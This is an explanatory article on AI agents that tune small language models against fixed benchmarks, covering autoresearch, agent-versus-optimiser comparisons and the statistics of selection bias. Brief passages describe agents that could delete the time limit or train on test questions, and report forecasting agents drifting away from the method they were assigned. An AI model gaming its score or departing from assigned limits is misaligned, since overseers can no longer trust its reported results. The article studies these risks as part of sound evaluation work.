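# AI agents that tune models against a fixed set of benchmarks, and the risk of overfitting to them

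## What does an agent do when it tunes a model to raise benchmark scores?

A tuning agent is a language model, with tools for editing files and running programs, that repeatedly changes how another model is trained, reads the resulting score and decides what to try next. Machine learning engineers do much the same by hand. The automated version became widely known in March 2026, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent work overnight without supervision. Such agents can make progress with little human effort, but they may overfit, producing a model that suits the tests used in the search better than it suits other tasks.

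A language model computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, and the model in autoresearch has about 50 million of them. A hyperparameter is a setting that somebody has to choose because training doesn't set it. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, extracted 14 hyperparameters from Karpathy's training script. They include the depth of the network (8 layers by default) and the batch size, which is how much text the model processes before each update of its parameters (524,288 tokens, or word pieces). They also include several learning rates, which control how much each update changes the parameters.

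A training recipe consists of hyperparameters, data, method and code. Data can matter as much as any setting. Karpathy made autoresearch by cutting down nanochat, a small-model project. According to nanochat's public log, *Leaderboard*, he swapped the training text several times and got worse results each time, until a collection named ClimbMix improved them immediately.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. One example is MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in dozens of subjects. A benchmark suite combines several benchmarks into one score. Nanochat uses a suite called CORE, which combines 22 tests and on which GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, scores 0.2565. The nanochat leaderboard ranks training recipes by how many hours they take, on one machine with eight graphics processors, to produce a model that beats GPT-2. OpenAI spent a week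 and roughly $43,000 training GPT-2. By the end of January 2026, Karpathy had cut the time to 3.04 hours and the cost to about $73, according to figures quoted in Willison (2026).

Tuning also needs three separate datasets. The agent fits the model's parameters on the training set and guides its search by scores on the search set, which most engineers call the validation set. The confirmation set is kept from the agent and used only to check the final model. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) shows why a confirmation set is useful. Shin, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, had agents write programs that combine 23 professional forecasts of euro-area growth into one. At each date, a program could use only past data, and the agents searched for the smallest error over 65 forecast dates ending in 2016. Shin added the years 2017 to 2025 after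 the search had finished.

All three of Shin's searches, 661 trials in total, beat the simple average of the forecasts on the search dates. Two of them still beat it on the later data, by smaller margins. The third had cut the error by 19% in the search but was 9% worse than the simple average on the later data. This check is imperfect because thirty-six quarters is a small sample and, as Shin warns, the language model may already have been trained on information about those years.

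Some tuning loops have no confirmation set. *MAGNET* (2026), a design for building specialist models automatically, uses one evaluation set to find errors, pick the winner and decide when to stop. The paper acknowledges the risk of overfitting and recommends a separate test set for final reporting. In the experiments in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026), the confirmation data never enter the agent's workspace, and in one set-up the agent learns only whether its score improved.

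### One round of autoresearch

Karpathy (2026) built *autoresearch* around three files. The agent must not change `prepare.py`, which fetches the data and contains the evaluation. It may change anything in `train.py`, which contains the whole model and its training procedure. The human writes and revises the instructions in `program.md`, which are in ordinary English.

The agent first runs the training script unchanged to get a baseline. Then it picks an idea, such as raising a learning rate from 0.04 to 0.05, edits `train.py` and saves the new version in version control. The script trains a model for exactly five minutes and prints a score. If the score has improved, the agent uses the edited script as the new starting point; otherwise, it restores the previous version. It logs the result as "keep", "discard" or "crash" and starts again. Each cycle of training and evaluation is a trial.

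The instructions leave the agent some room for judgement. Under those in a copy of *autoresearch* that a user adapted for Apple computers, a tiny improvement that adds twenty lines of ugly code is probably not worth keeping, while the same improvement from deleting code certainly is. The agent must also never stop to ask whether to continue, since the human may be asleep.

The five-minute limit allows about 12 trials an hour, or 100 in a night. It also allows a fair comparison between very different changes. A bigger network is kept only if it learns more in the same five minutes, although it processes less text in that time. The drawback, as Karpathy points out, is that the loop finds the best model for one particular machine and time budget, and results from different machines are not comparable.

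The score is validation bits per byte. For each token in a held-back text, the model has assigned some probability p to the token that actually comes next. The evaluation turns this into a cost of −log₂ p bits: one bit if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, three bits if it gave it one eighth. It then adds up the costs and divides by B, the length of the text in bytes (in English, a byte is roughly a letter):

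bits per byte = −[log₂ p(t₁) + log₂ p(t₂) + … + log₂ p(tₙ)] / B

A lower score is better. A score of 1.0 means a program could use the model's predictions to store the text in one bit per letter, compared with eight in an ordinary text file. Dividing by bytes instead of tokens keeps the comparison fair, as charleslow's software notes, *karpathy/autoresearch*, explain. If an agent switched to longer word pieces as tokens, the model would make fewer but harder predictions, and that alone would change a per-token score.

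According to the technology news site VentureBeat, the agent lowered the score from 0.9979 to 0.9697 in one overnight run of 126 trials. Karpathy then ran a private version for two days on a 12-layer model. Kahn (2026), in *'The Karpathy Loop'*, reports about 700 trials and 20 useful changes, or roughly one for every 35 trials. When Karpathy applied those changes to the 24-layer model on the nanochat leaderboard, the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, an 11% improvement on a project he had thought was well tuned.

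Other researchers have used agents to optimize a benchmark suite score directly. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a 38.7% rise in the CORE score of a small nanochat model. The evaluation group METR (2026) counted four recent entries credited to AI agents by April in a separate public contest for fast training.

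Some critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered automated machine learning, or AutoML, in which programs have for years searched over hyperparameters and network designs. The two are related, but older systems mostly choose from options that a person has fixed in advance, whereas an agent can rewrite the code, and in some set-ups the data, so that "the notion of a 'hyperparameter' dissolves", as Karpathy put it on the discussion site Hacker News. He conceded there that many of the early changes were ordinary adjustments of settings, and whether the extra freedom beats a standard optimiser has to be tested by experiment. In a second round, he suggested another project as a source of ideas, and the agent wrote new network components, some of which helped cut the time again, to 1.65 hours, as he reported in another Hacker News thread.

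### What the agent maximises

Write r for a training recipe and sᵢ(r) for the score that the resulting model gets on test i. With a weight wᵢ for each test, the agent's task is to find the recipe that maximises

S(r) = w₁s₁(r) + w₂s₂(r) + … + wₙsₙ(r)

In a suite of 22 equally weighted tests, each weight is 1/22, so a 22-point gain on one test counts as much as a one-point gain on every test. Autoresearch is the simplest case, with one test and the sign reversed because a lower score is better.

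S(r) is a measured score. It depends partly on chance because it comes from a limited number of questions and usually from a single training run. The expected score, μ(r), is the average the recipe would get over unlimited fresh questions of the same kind and many repetitions of the training. Nobody can observe μ(r) directly, but the nanochat log shows how much S(r) can vary while μ(r) stays the same. Karpathy ran the same command seven times, and the CORE scores ranged from 0.2512 to 0.2677, with a mean of 0.2571. Four of the seven models beat GPT-2 and three did not.

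The skill that the benchmark stands for is distinct from both. People care about MMLU because they want a model that knows things, and about bits per byte because good prediction of text tends to go with good use of language. A recipe could have an excellent μ(r), confirmed by any number of fresh questions, and still produce a model that performs disappointingly in real use. One user asked Karpathy whether the drop from 0.9979 to 0.9697 would be noticeable. He answered that the gains were "real and substantial" as performance per unit of computing. That answer concerns efficiency on this measure and leaves open how much better the model writes.

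Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes the target. This happens in several ways, which call for different remedies. A tuning agent is unusually exposed to them because, as *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026) points out, it makes hundreds of decisions in a row with no human watching.

### Four sources of a higher score

When S(r) goes up, the rise can come from four places, and one rise can mix several of them.

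Capability gain is improvement that also shows up on other tests and uses of the same skill. The 20 changes from Karpathy's two-day run are a fair example. The agent found them on a 12-layer model, and they also worked on a 24-layer model. Five repeated runs of the larger model averaged 0.2690 on CORE after less training than before. Both models belong to the same family, so this is evidence of a better recipe for small language models of that design, but only weak evidence about very large ones.

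When an agent picks the highest of many noisy scores, part of that score is luck, which is called selection bias. If someone had presented Karpathy's seven identical runs as seven different ideas and kept the best, it would have looked 0.0105 better than the average by luck alone. Something similar happened in autoresearch, where a Hacker News reader noticed that the last "kept improvement" on a published chart was a change of the random seed from 42 to 137. The seed only initializes the random number generator used in training, so we learn nothing about how to train a model from a lucky seed. *Auto-research*, a post by the blogger adlrocha, reports that some gains from one session also failed to reappear in the next, and Karpathy commented, "These things are fragile."

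A benchmark-specific gain carries over to new questions of the same kind but not to other tests of the same skill. For example, if an agent adds thousands of four-option arithmetic problems to the training data because the benchmark uses that format, the model may get better at choosing among four options, even on new problems, but no better at writing out an answer when it has no options to choose from. The five-minute limit in autoresearch could lead to a similar effect. Another Hacker News reader worried about changes that speed up the first five minutes of training but then hold the model back. Such a change would improve the result every time the five-minute test was rerun, even on new text, but worsen it in a three-hour run.

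An illegitimate gain is an increase in score that the agent gets by breaking the rules of the task, for example by training on the test questions. In autoresearch, the agent could delete the five-minute limit. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) uses the same set-up, and its task text explicitly puts the time budget, the data and the scoring function off limits. In Karpathy's version, charleslow found no technical barrier enforcing the instructions, but concluded that the prompt was enough for this set-up.

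Shin's forecasting agents had less clear instructions. They were told to tune one particular method without combining it with others, but also to try "more radical approaches" if progress stalled. In all three searches, the agents drifted towards other methods as the easy gains ran out. In the search with the lowest error, the agent had left the assigned method altogether for a different way of combining the forecasts, and its result also did best on the data from 2017 onwards.

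## How does the agent search over training choices, and does it beat standard methods?

Standard optimisers treat training as a black box and choose which recipe to try next from the scores of earlier ones. A tuning agent can also read the training code and error messages, and draw on knowledge of machine learning. On the autoresearch task, the best agent that Ferreira and colleagues tried roughly tied with the best standard optimiser, and a hybrid of agent and optimiser scored better than either. Agents have beaten standard optimisers more clearly where each trial takes a lot of compute, or where the largest gains come from changes outside a fixed list of settings.

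### How standard methods choose the next trial

Trying every combination of values quickly becomes impractical as the number of hyperparameters grows. With three values for each of the 14 hyperparameters in autoresearch, there are 3¹⁴ (4,782,969) combinations. At five minutes each, one machine would take about 45 years to try them all.

Random search draws each setting independently from a range that a person has fixed. It usually samples learning rates on a logarithmic scale, so the range from 0.01 to 0.1 gets about as many tries as the range from 0.1 to 1. It doesn't use the results of earlier trials to choose later ones. Even so, the chance that at least one of n trials lands among the best 5% of recipes in the range is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which passes 95% at 59 trials, however many settings there are. But if the range is badly chosen, the best 5% may not be very good.

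The tree-structured Parzen estimator (TPE), which James Bergstra and colleagues published in 2011, uses the scores of past trials:

1. Run a few random trials.
2. Sort all trials so far by score and split them into a small good group and the rest.
3. For each hyperparameter, estimate how densely the good trials cover each value x, by placing a small bell curve on every value tried and adding the curves up. Call this l(x), and call the same estimate for the other trials g(x).
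4. Draw some candidates from l(x) and run the one with the highest ratio l(x)/g(x).
5. Add the result to the record and go back to step 2.

If good trials are three times as dense as bad ones around a learning rate of 0.05, and a quarter as dense around 0.15, the next trial will probably be near 0.05. A crashed trial counts as a very bad one, so it raises g(x) around its settings and steers the search away from them. The ratio has a justification in probability theory. If γ is the share of trials in the good group, the expected improvement from trying x (the average amount by which it would beat the score that separates the groups) is proportional to

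1 / [γ + (1 − γ) g(x)/l(x)]

which is largest where l(x)/g(x) is largest.

CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy, draws groups of recipes from a normal distribution with centre m, width σ and shape C. Each recipe is x = m + σz, where z comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix C. After testing a group, CMA-ES moves m to a weighted average of the better recipes and stretches C in the directions where they lay. It widens σ if m keeps moving the same way and narrows it if successive moves cancel out. Suppose deeper networks do well only with smaller batches. The simplest form of TPE models each hyperparameter separately and can miss this. CMA-ES represents it as a correlation in C, so later recipes tend to combine deeper networks with smaller batches.

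Another way to save computing is to stop weak runs early. Suppose a full run takes 81 minutes. One can train 81 recipes for one minute each, then the best 27 for three minutes, the best nine for nine minutes, the best three for 27 and the last one for the full 81. Even if every stage starts from scratch, this takes 405 minutes, compared with 6,561 for training all 81 recipes to the end. But it can discard a recipe after the first minute that starts slowly and would have finished well. Hyperband, a method by Lisha Li and colleagues, therefore repeats the process with different settings, ranging from many recipes with very short first runs to a few recipes with long ones.

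### How an agent chooses

In the version of autoresearch that Ferreira and colleagues tested, the agent gets a new prompt for every trial, containing the best `train.py` so far, a list of earlier experiments with their results, the best score and the memory limit. The language model answers with one line explaining its idea and a complete new training file. The agent has no equivalent of l(x) or C, so on every trial the model has to read the list again and work out what it implies about what to try next.

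The agent instead has prior knowledge, and *A Closer Look at Agentic BBO* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this helps. It gave an agent six practical optimisation tasks, including database tuning and chip layout, first with the names of the task and its settings hidden and then with them visible. Seeing the names raised the agent's average score from 0.465 to 0.595, on a scale that rewards both quick progress and a good final result. Adding expert advice lowered the score to 0.569, because the advice helped on some tasks and misled the agent on others.

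Agents also differ in what they keep. Autoresearch is greedy, since it keeps only its best recipe so far. A tree-search agent keeps many earlier versions and can return to any of them. One common rule goes back to the version with the highest value of

average score of its descendants + c√(ln N / n)

where n is the number of times the agent has already visited that version, N is the number of visits to its parent and c sets how adventurous the search is. Rarely visited versions get a bonus, so the search doesn't spend everything on an early favourite. An evolutionary agent keeps a population of candidates and asks the language model to vary the better ones.

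In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) compared six research agents on 18 machine learning tasks and found that more elaborate search strategies did not reliably give better results. All six agents used the same language model (GPT-5.4), code editor and budget of 100 trials, and each ran three times on every task. The agents saw only validation scores, and the framework then tested the best version on a confirmation set. The most complex agent, a four-stage tree search called The AI Scientist v2, improved the test results by 0.193 of the metric's full range on average, while greedy autoresearch improved them by 0.192. An evolutionary agent improved them by 0.151, and another tree-search agent, which used a rule like the one above, came joint last with 0.132.

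Zou and colleagues think the tasks explain this. A greedy agent improves quickly when many small edits help, but it gets stuck when most edits fail, because it discards every version that isn't immediately better. The team built an agent that starts greedily and branches out after a run of trials without progress, and it scored 0.208. This is encouraging but not strong evidence. A 0.27 gain on a single task would be enough to produce its 0.015 lead in the 18-task average, and the tree-search agent's results on one task had a standard deviation of 0.339 between runs.

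### Nine methods on the autoresearch task

The FML-bench comparison was between agents only. Ferreira and colleagues put agents and standard optimisers on the same task in March 2026, with nine methods:

- four standard ones: random search, TPE, CMA-ES and SMAC, which predicts scores with a large set of decision trees
- four that rely on a language model: an agent that edits the code, an agent that may only choose values for the 14 hyperparameters, and two versions of LLAMBO, in which a language model predicts the scores for an optimiser
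- a hybrid called Centaur.

The researchers left out Hyperband to compare how well each method learns from complete trials. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one GPU, not counting the time the language model took to answer. They repeated every search with three random seeds. All searches started from Karpathy's default recipe, which scores about 0.991 bits per byte. The main language model was Qwen3.5-27B, a freely downloadable model with 27 billion parameters. Some searches used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which were among the strongest models at the time.

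| Method | Best score (mean ± standard deviation) | Trials that ran out of memory |
|---|---|---|
| Centaur, Opus 4.6 | 0.9739 ± 0.0012 | 17% |
| Centaur, Qwen 27B | 0.9763 ± 0.0005 | 15% |
| TPE | 0.9768 ± 0.0019 | 11% |
| Code-editing agent, Opus 4.6 | 0.9770 ± 0.0027 | 5% |
| SMAC | 0.9778 ± 0.0020 | 36% |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 ± 0.0036 | 16% |
| Code-editing agent, Qwen 27B | 0.9814 ± 0.0046 | 12% |
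| Code-editing agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9826 ± 0.0004 | 3% |
| LLAMBO, as first published | 0.9862 ± 0.0041 | 48% |
| Random search | 0.9873 ± 0.0021 | 56% |
| LLAMBO, Optuna version | 0.9882 ± 0.0012 | 61% |
| Agent limited to 14 settings, Qwen 27B | 0.9904 ± 0.0002 | 1% |

The paper concludes that standard methods beat agents and that code editing narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The variation between seeds supports only part of this conclusion. TPE leads the code-editing agent with Opus 4.6 by 0.0002. With three runs each, the standard error of that difference (roughly the size one would expect from chance) is about 0.0019, so the two are tied. That agent is also slightly ahead of CMA-ES. TPE's lead over random search is 0.0105, more than six standard errors, and is very unlikely to be chance. Centaur with Opus 4.6 leads TPE by 0.0029, a little over two standard errors, which is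 suggestive for so few runs. With the cheaper language models, Centaur's lead over TPE is 0.0005 or less and could easily be luck.

The agent limited to 14 settings did worst, hardly improving on the default. It almost never crashed because it changed the settings very little between trials. If each setting's range counts as one unit, the average distance between its consecutive trials was 0.057, compared with 0.413 for TPE and 1.382 for random search. This agent ran on Qwen models, so the result doesn't show how Opus 4.6 would handle a fixed list of settings.

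Ferreira and colleagues attribute much of the difference to running out of GPU memory, which happens when a large network is trained with a large batch. TPE and CMA-ES soon learned to avoid such recipes, while both LLAMBO versions crashed about as often as random search. The researchers take this as a sign that small and mid-sized language models lose track of what has already failed. That may be right, but the Optuna version of LLAMBO doesn't pass failed trials to the part of the method that predicts scores, which would explain some of its crashes.

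Crashes also took up a smaller share of the time than of the trials. A trial that runs out of memory stops within 30 seconds, so random search, with 568 trials per run, lost under three of its 24 hours to crashes. It still completed about 250 trials, against 282 for TPE, so most of its deficit must come from the settings it tested in those trials. SMAC's results support this, since 36% of its trials crashed and it still came close to TPE.

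All the scores in the table come from the search set, and the study has no confirmation set, so the results show only which methods are good at lowering the search score. Each score is also the best of roughly 300 or more trials, which introduces some selection bias. Nobody has checked whether the recipes would rank in the same order on new text.

### How Centaur combines the two

Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model that chooses some of the recipes. In 70% of trials, Centaur runs the recipe that CMA-ES proposes. In the other 30%, the language model receives the proposal together with the optimiser's internal state: the centre m, the width σ, a summary of the covariance matrix C, the five best recipes and the last 20 trials. It may replace the proposal, and the 27-billion-parameter model did so every time. CMA-ES then uses the result to update its search distribution, even if the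 language model chose the recipe. Ferreira and colleagues picked CMA-ES because this state is easy to put into words, since the centre is itself a recipe and the width is a single number.

In one of these turns, CMA-ES proposed batch sizes of 61 and 133,143 and a setting in which every layer attends to the whole text. The language model changed the batch sizes to 64 and 131,072, powers of two that suit the hardware, and had each layer attend only to nearby text, which takes less compute. It also raised a learning rate from 0.208 to 0.3. The revised configuration got the best score of the search up to then.

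It's less clear that the language model's proposals are better on average. In the one search that the paper breaks down, the model chose 88 of 275 trials and produced 6 of the 24 improvements. It produced about one improvement for every 15 of its trials, while CMA-ES produced about one for every 10. The benefit may be more consistent results. CMA-ES had both the best run (0.9741) and one of the more mediocre runs (0.9829) among the leading standard methods, and adding Qwen 27B cut its standard deviation from 0.0036 to 0.0005.

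Letting the language model choose more of the trials made the results worse. When Qwen 27B chose 80% of them, the average score worsened to 0.9902, close to where the search had started. When a model with 0.8 billion parameters chose only 10%, the score was 0.9744, nearly as good as with Opus 4.6, but this result comes from two seeds and is the best of five ratios tried.

### Where agents do better

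Stronger models have come out since, and agents have led in several later comparisons. *AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 tasks from public research code and allows five trials on each, at about a tenth of the normal training length. A score of 0 means no change from the starting recipe, and 1 means reaching the published result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 0.305. Among the standard methods, a combination of Hyperband and Bayesian optimisation averaged 0.018, random search −0.034 and TPE −0.113.

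These numbers overstate the agents' advantage because the benchmark scores the fifth trial instead of the best one. In a random search, the fifth trial is just another random recipe. A real user would keep the best run, including the starting recipe, so no method could score below zero. Scoring the fifth trial can also hurt agents. On one image recognition task with full-length training, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised accuracy from 35.5% to 48.2% on its second trial but ended at 28.5% on its fifth. Five trials also give TPE very few results to learn from. The benchmark shares a limitation with the autoresearch comparison, because it has no hidden test set and the score visible during the search is also the final score.

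A good starting point can make an agent look better than it is. *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, a 2026 paper on tabular data, traces a language model's apparent early advantage to the default configuration it started with. The model's own proposals added at most 0.4 percentage points on the search objective and no measurable gain on held-out data. When standard search started from the same default, it matched the model within a few trials and then outperformed it.

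The comparison by Chen and colleagues in October 2026 avoids this problem by giving every method the same initial trials. On its hyperparameter tasks, an agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 0.554, ahead of 0.432 for Bayesian optimisation and 0.361 for CMA-ES. Newer and more expensive models didn't have a large lead. On a single hyperparameter task, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.617 and a standard Bayesian optimiser scored 0.585, beating three of the seven language models. Because 70% of the score depends on the average result during the search, a method that improves quickly and then stalls can still score well.

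The clearest win for an agent is in training speed. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system that tunes how a large training job uses its hardware. The agent chooses how to split the model over dozens of GPUs, what to keep in memory and what to recompute. The score is the number of tokens each GPU processes per second. A separate check rejects changes that are known to alter what the model learns. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and all methods had the same budget of GPU-hours and three attempts per model.

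| Method | Speed gain, MiniMax-M2 | Speed gain, GLM-4.5 | Launches (MiniMax-M2 / GLM-4.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATTUNE | 164.2% | 33.9% | 13.3 / 8.3 |
| TPE | 46.6% | 1.8% | 35.0 / 19.7 |
| TPE with a memory filter | 55.5% | 3.9% | 22.7 / 13.7 |
| Random search | 32.7% | 7.8% | 38.0 / 22.7 |
| OptiCo, another agent | 22.4% | 0.0% | 26.0 / 22.7 |

In one of the three GLM-4.5 attempts, the agent first put the parts of the model that exchange the most data on the same machine, which gained nothing. Then it stopped splitting individual layers across GPUs, and the job ran out of memory. A standard optimiser would have recorded a failure and tried something else. The agent traced the crash to stored intermediate results and set the job to recompute them when needed, and this gave it its best recipe so far. When it later undid the first change, the job became about 38% slower, so the change that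 hadn't helped the old recipe did help the new one. This attempt ended with a gain of 54.7%. In the other two, the agent didn't retry after the crash, although its instructions told it to, and the gains were 22.4% and 24.7%.

OptiCo ran on the same language model as ATTUNE but did worse than TPE on both models, so using an agent isn't enough. OptiCo can change only 11 settings, while ATTUNE can change anything the training software exposes. ATTUNE also had written lessons from earlier tuning jobs. In a separate test on a smaller model, removing its written instructions and lessons cut its average gain from 88.0% to 66.9%. The gains also depend heavily on the starting recipe. The MiniMax-M2 recipe was written for a different kind of training on twice as many GPUs. The Mixtral-8x22B recipe came from a hardware vendor's own benchmark, and ATTUNE found nothing better. With Claude Opus 5.5, ATTUNE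 sped up four of NVIDIA's benchmark recipes by 7% to 26%, but Fan and colleagues ran no standard optimiser on those.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training favours those that score well. The best settings can change during a run, which gives an agent another opportunity to help. *LLMZERO* (Fang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) builds a tree of saved models. At each step, the agent studies the training curves, picks a saved model and continues training it with new settings. Every 15 minutes, a second agent compares the current run with the best one and may stop it. This second agent ended 62% of runs early, saving an estimated 40% to 60% of the computing. Hyperband also drops weak runs, but it uses a fixed rule instead of an agent's judgement of the curves.

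Fang and colleagues report that the agent achieved relative gains of 6% to 15% over grid search on four tasks with separate test questions. It clearly beat random search on questions about scientific papers (42.6% against 37.6%), but the one-point difference on chemistry (40.5% against 39.4%) could be due to chance, because the test had 500 questions and was apparently run only once. Random and grid search each had eight trials, while the agent had up to 16 shorter steps, so they used roughly similar amounts of computing. Most of the agent's advantage seems to come from being able to change settings partway through training. Without that ability, its score on a music theory task fell from 82.2% to 72.8%. The schedule it found for music scored 41.3% when reused unchanged on chemistry, slightly better than the agent's own search there, but did much worse on the scientific papers.

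### Which choices suit an agent, and why it makes so many trials

Agents seem to do best when they can learn from a failed trial why it failed, when settings depend on each other in ways an engineer would recognise, and when the best change isn't among the predefined settings. In *Large Discovery Models* (2026), a plain autoresearch loop stalled at 0.9767 after about 255 trials, while a more elaborate search system reached 0.9342 under the same five-minute limit by changing the program. The starting score differed from that in Ferreira's experiment, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But the more elaborate system's drop of 0.073 from its starting score is about four times the largest drop from any of Ferreira's methods, which suggests that much of the possible gain on this task lies outside the 14 settings.

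Agents do worse at adjusting numerical settings when the next step depends on weighing hundreds of past results. Chen and colleagues found that a standard optimiser can take over that part. When an agent ran the early trials and an optimiser called TuRBO ran the rest, the score was 0.570, about the same as the agent alone (0.569) and much better than TuRBO alone (0.475).

Yet agents often choose numerical adjustment when they are free to do anything. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave systems including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 adjusted settings such as hyperparameters and training length without changing how the model learns. They averaged 0.126, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The 122 that changed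 the objective, the learning rule or the data averaged 0.226. More capable systems may be more willing to try such changes, so the difference doesn't prove that the changes caused the higher scores. Only 8% of submissions made such changes at the lowest reasoning effort, compared with 64% at the highest.

How many trials an agent makes depends mostly on how much compute each one takes. In the GLM-4.5 search, ATTUNE used about 80 GPU-hours per launch and stopped after eight or so launches. An autoresearch trial takes a twelfth of a GPU-hour, so nearly a thousand of them would use as much compute as one ATTUNE launch. Testing a mediocre idea therefore wastes very little compute, and it makes sense to let the agent run all night. In FML-bench, the autoresearch agent reached its highest validation score at trial 91 of 100 on average, so stopping it halfway would usually have produced a lower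 score.

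## Why does the best score found in a search overstate the model?

The best score in a search overstates the model because of selection bias, which economists call the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. Even if the bidders' guesses are right on average, the highest is usually too high. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites classroom auctions of a jar worth $8.00, in which the winning bid averaged $10.01.

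The size of the overstatement depends mainly on how many questions the test has, how many trials the search runs and how much the recipes really differ. It is easiest to calculate if somebody fixes the list of trials before seeing any scores. A tuning agent instead chooses each trial based on earlier scores, which can increase the overstatement, but picking the best score from 100 equally good recipes can by itself produce an apparent gain of 23 points.

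### Where the noise comes from

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from an unlimited pool. A model that would get 50% on the whole pool will score higher on a test that happens to include many questions it can answer.

Language models also usually pick each word at random from the likely ones, so the same model can get a question right once and wrong the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that when two models take the same test, this randomness usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. The effect is largest on short tests. AIME 2024, a maths exam often used as a benchmark, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 points. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) found that scores on this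 exam varied by up to 15 points when nine models were run 20 times each.

The random seed used in training also adds noise, as Karpathy's seven identical nanochat runs showed. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), a test of agents that improve language models, reports results for a 4-billion-parameter model over three training seeds. Most of the standard deviations were between one and three points, and the largest was 6.9. A lucky seed can produce a slightly better model, so the gain may be real for anyone who keeps those exact parameters. But the gain disappears when someone retrains with the same recipe or applies the recipe to a larger model, as Karpathy did with his agent's changes.

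### The best of 100 equal recipes

Suppose a model has probability p of answering each question correctly, and the test has n independent questions. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between the score and p, is

s = √(p(1 − p)/n)

At p = 50%, the standard error is 9.1 percentage points for 30 questions and 1.58 points for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many questions. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, warns that a 2-point gap is often within the noise even on a few thousand questions.

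The formula understates the standard error when questions come in groups. In DROP, a reading test, 9,622 questions share 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage may get several questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points for one of Anthropic's models on DROP, about three times the 0.44 points the formula gives.

Now suppose that an agent runs k trials and all the recipes are equally good. Each score is p plus a random error. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest of them is on average E(k) standard errors above zero, where

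E(k) = k ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)ᵏ⁻¹ dz

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the area under the curve to the left of z. For z to be the highest error, one of the k errors must fall at z and the other k − 1 below it. E(k) is 1.03 for four trials, 1.77 for 16, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000.

If an agent tries 100 recipes that would all get 50% in the long run, the best score should be about 2.5 standard errors above 50%. That is 73% on the 30-question test (50 + 2.5 × 9.1) and 54% on the 1,000-question test (50 + 2.5 × 1.58). Someone who saw only the starting score and the best score on the short test would think the agent had greatly improved the model, although no recipe was better than any other.

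The overstatement grows slowly with more trials. Going from 100 trials to 1,000 raises the expected best score on the longer test only from about 54% to 55%. A short test is therefore a bigger problem than a long search, at least when nobody uses earlier scores to choose later trials.

*Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists the AIME 2024 scores of one unchanged model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, under 16 random seeds. The scores range from 18.3% to 36.7%, with a mean of 28.4% and a standard deviation of 4.8 points. The formula predicts that the best of 16 will be about 28.4 + 1.77 × 4.8, or 36.9%, very close to the observed 36.7%.

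The recipes an agent tries are usually not all equally good. If they were, the highest score would come about halfway through a search on average. The autoresearch agent in FML-bench tended to reach its highest score near the end, so its recipes must have improved during the search, at least on the search set. We can't tell from this how much of the final score was luck.

It can also be hard to know k. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues point out in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters* (2025) that people often try several ways of preparing their data and keep the one that works best, without realising that this is a form of tuning. Those trials count towards k too. An agent that logs every run makes them easier to count, but its log doesn't include what the user tried by hand beforehand.

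### When models get the same questions right

The calculation so far treats the errors of the 100 recipes as independent. But all the recipes are tested on the same questions, and Wang found that models with similar overall accuracy tend to do similarly on individual questions. If the test happens to be easy, all the scores rise together and no recipe gains an advantage.

Suppose any two scores have correlation c. Each error then consists of a shared part with variance cs² and a separate part with variance (1 − c)s². The shared part averages zero over many possible tests and can't affect which recipe wins. The expected overstatement therefore shrinks to

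√(1 − c) × s × E(k)

With c = 0.5, the best of 100 equal recipes should score about 66% on the 30-question test instead of 73%, and just under 53% on the 1,000-question test instead of 54%. With c = 0.9, the figures are 57% and 51%.

Wang's measurements suggest that c is typically about 0.5. On many benchmarks, the variance of the difference between two models' scores, 2(1 − c)s², is about as large as the variance of one model's score, s². Two recipes that differ only in a learning rate should agree on more questions than two unrelated models, so their c should be higher, but it stays below 1 as long as each model samples its answers separately. Wang used a 500-question software test to compare two training runs that began from the same model. The choice of questions added only about a sixth as much noise to the comparison as the sampling of answers did.

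Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the overstatement in their own search program, ORCETRA, which tries standard models on tables of data. Its first version scored every candidate on the test set and reported the best score. They first estimated that this could inflate accuracy by up to 1.30 points. Then they reran the search, recorded every candidate's test score, and compared the best one with the test score of the candidate they would have picked using a separate validation set. The difference was only 0.27 points.

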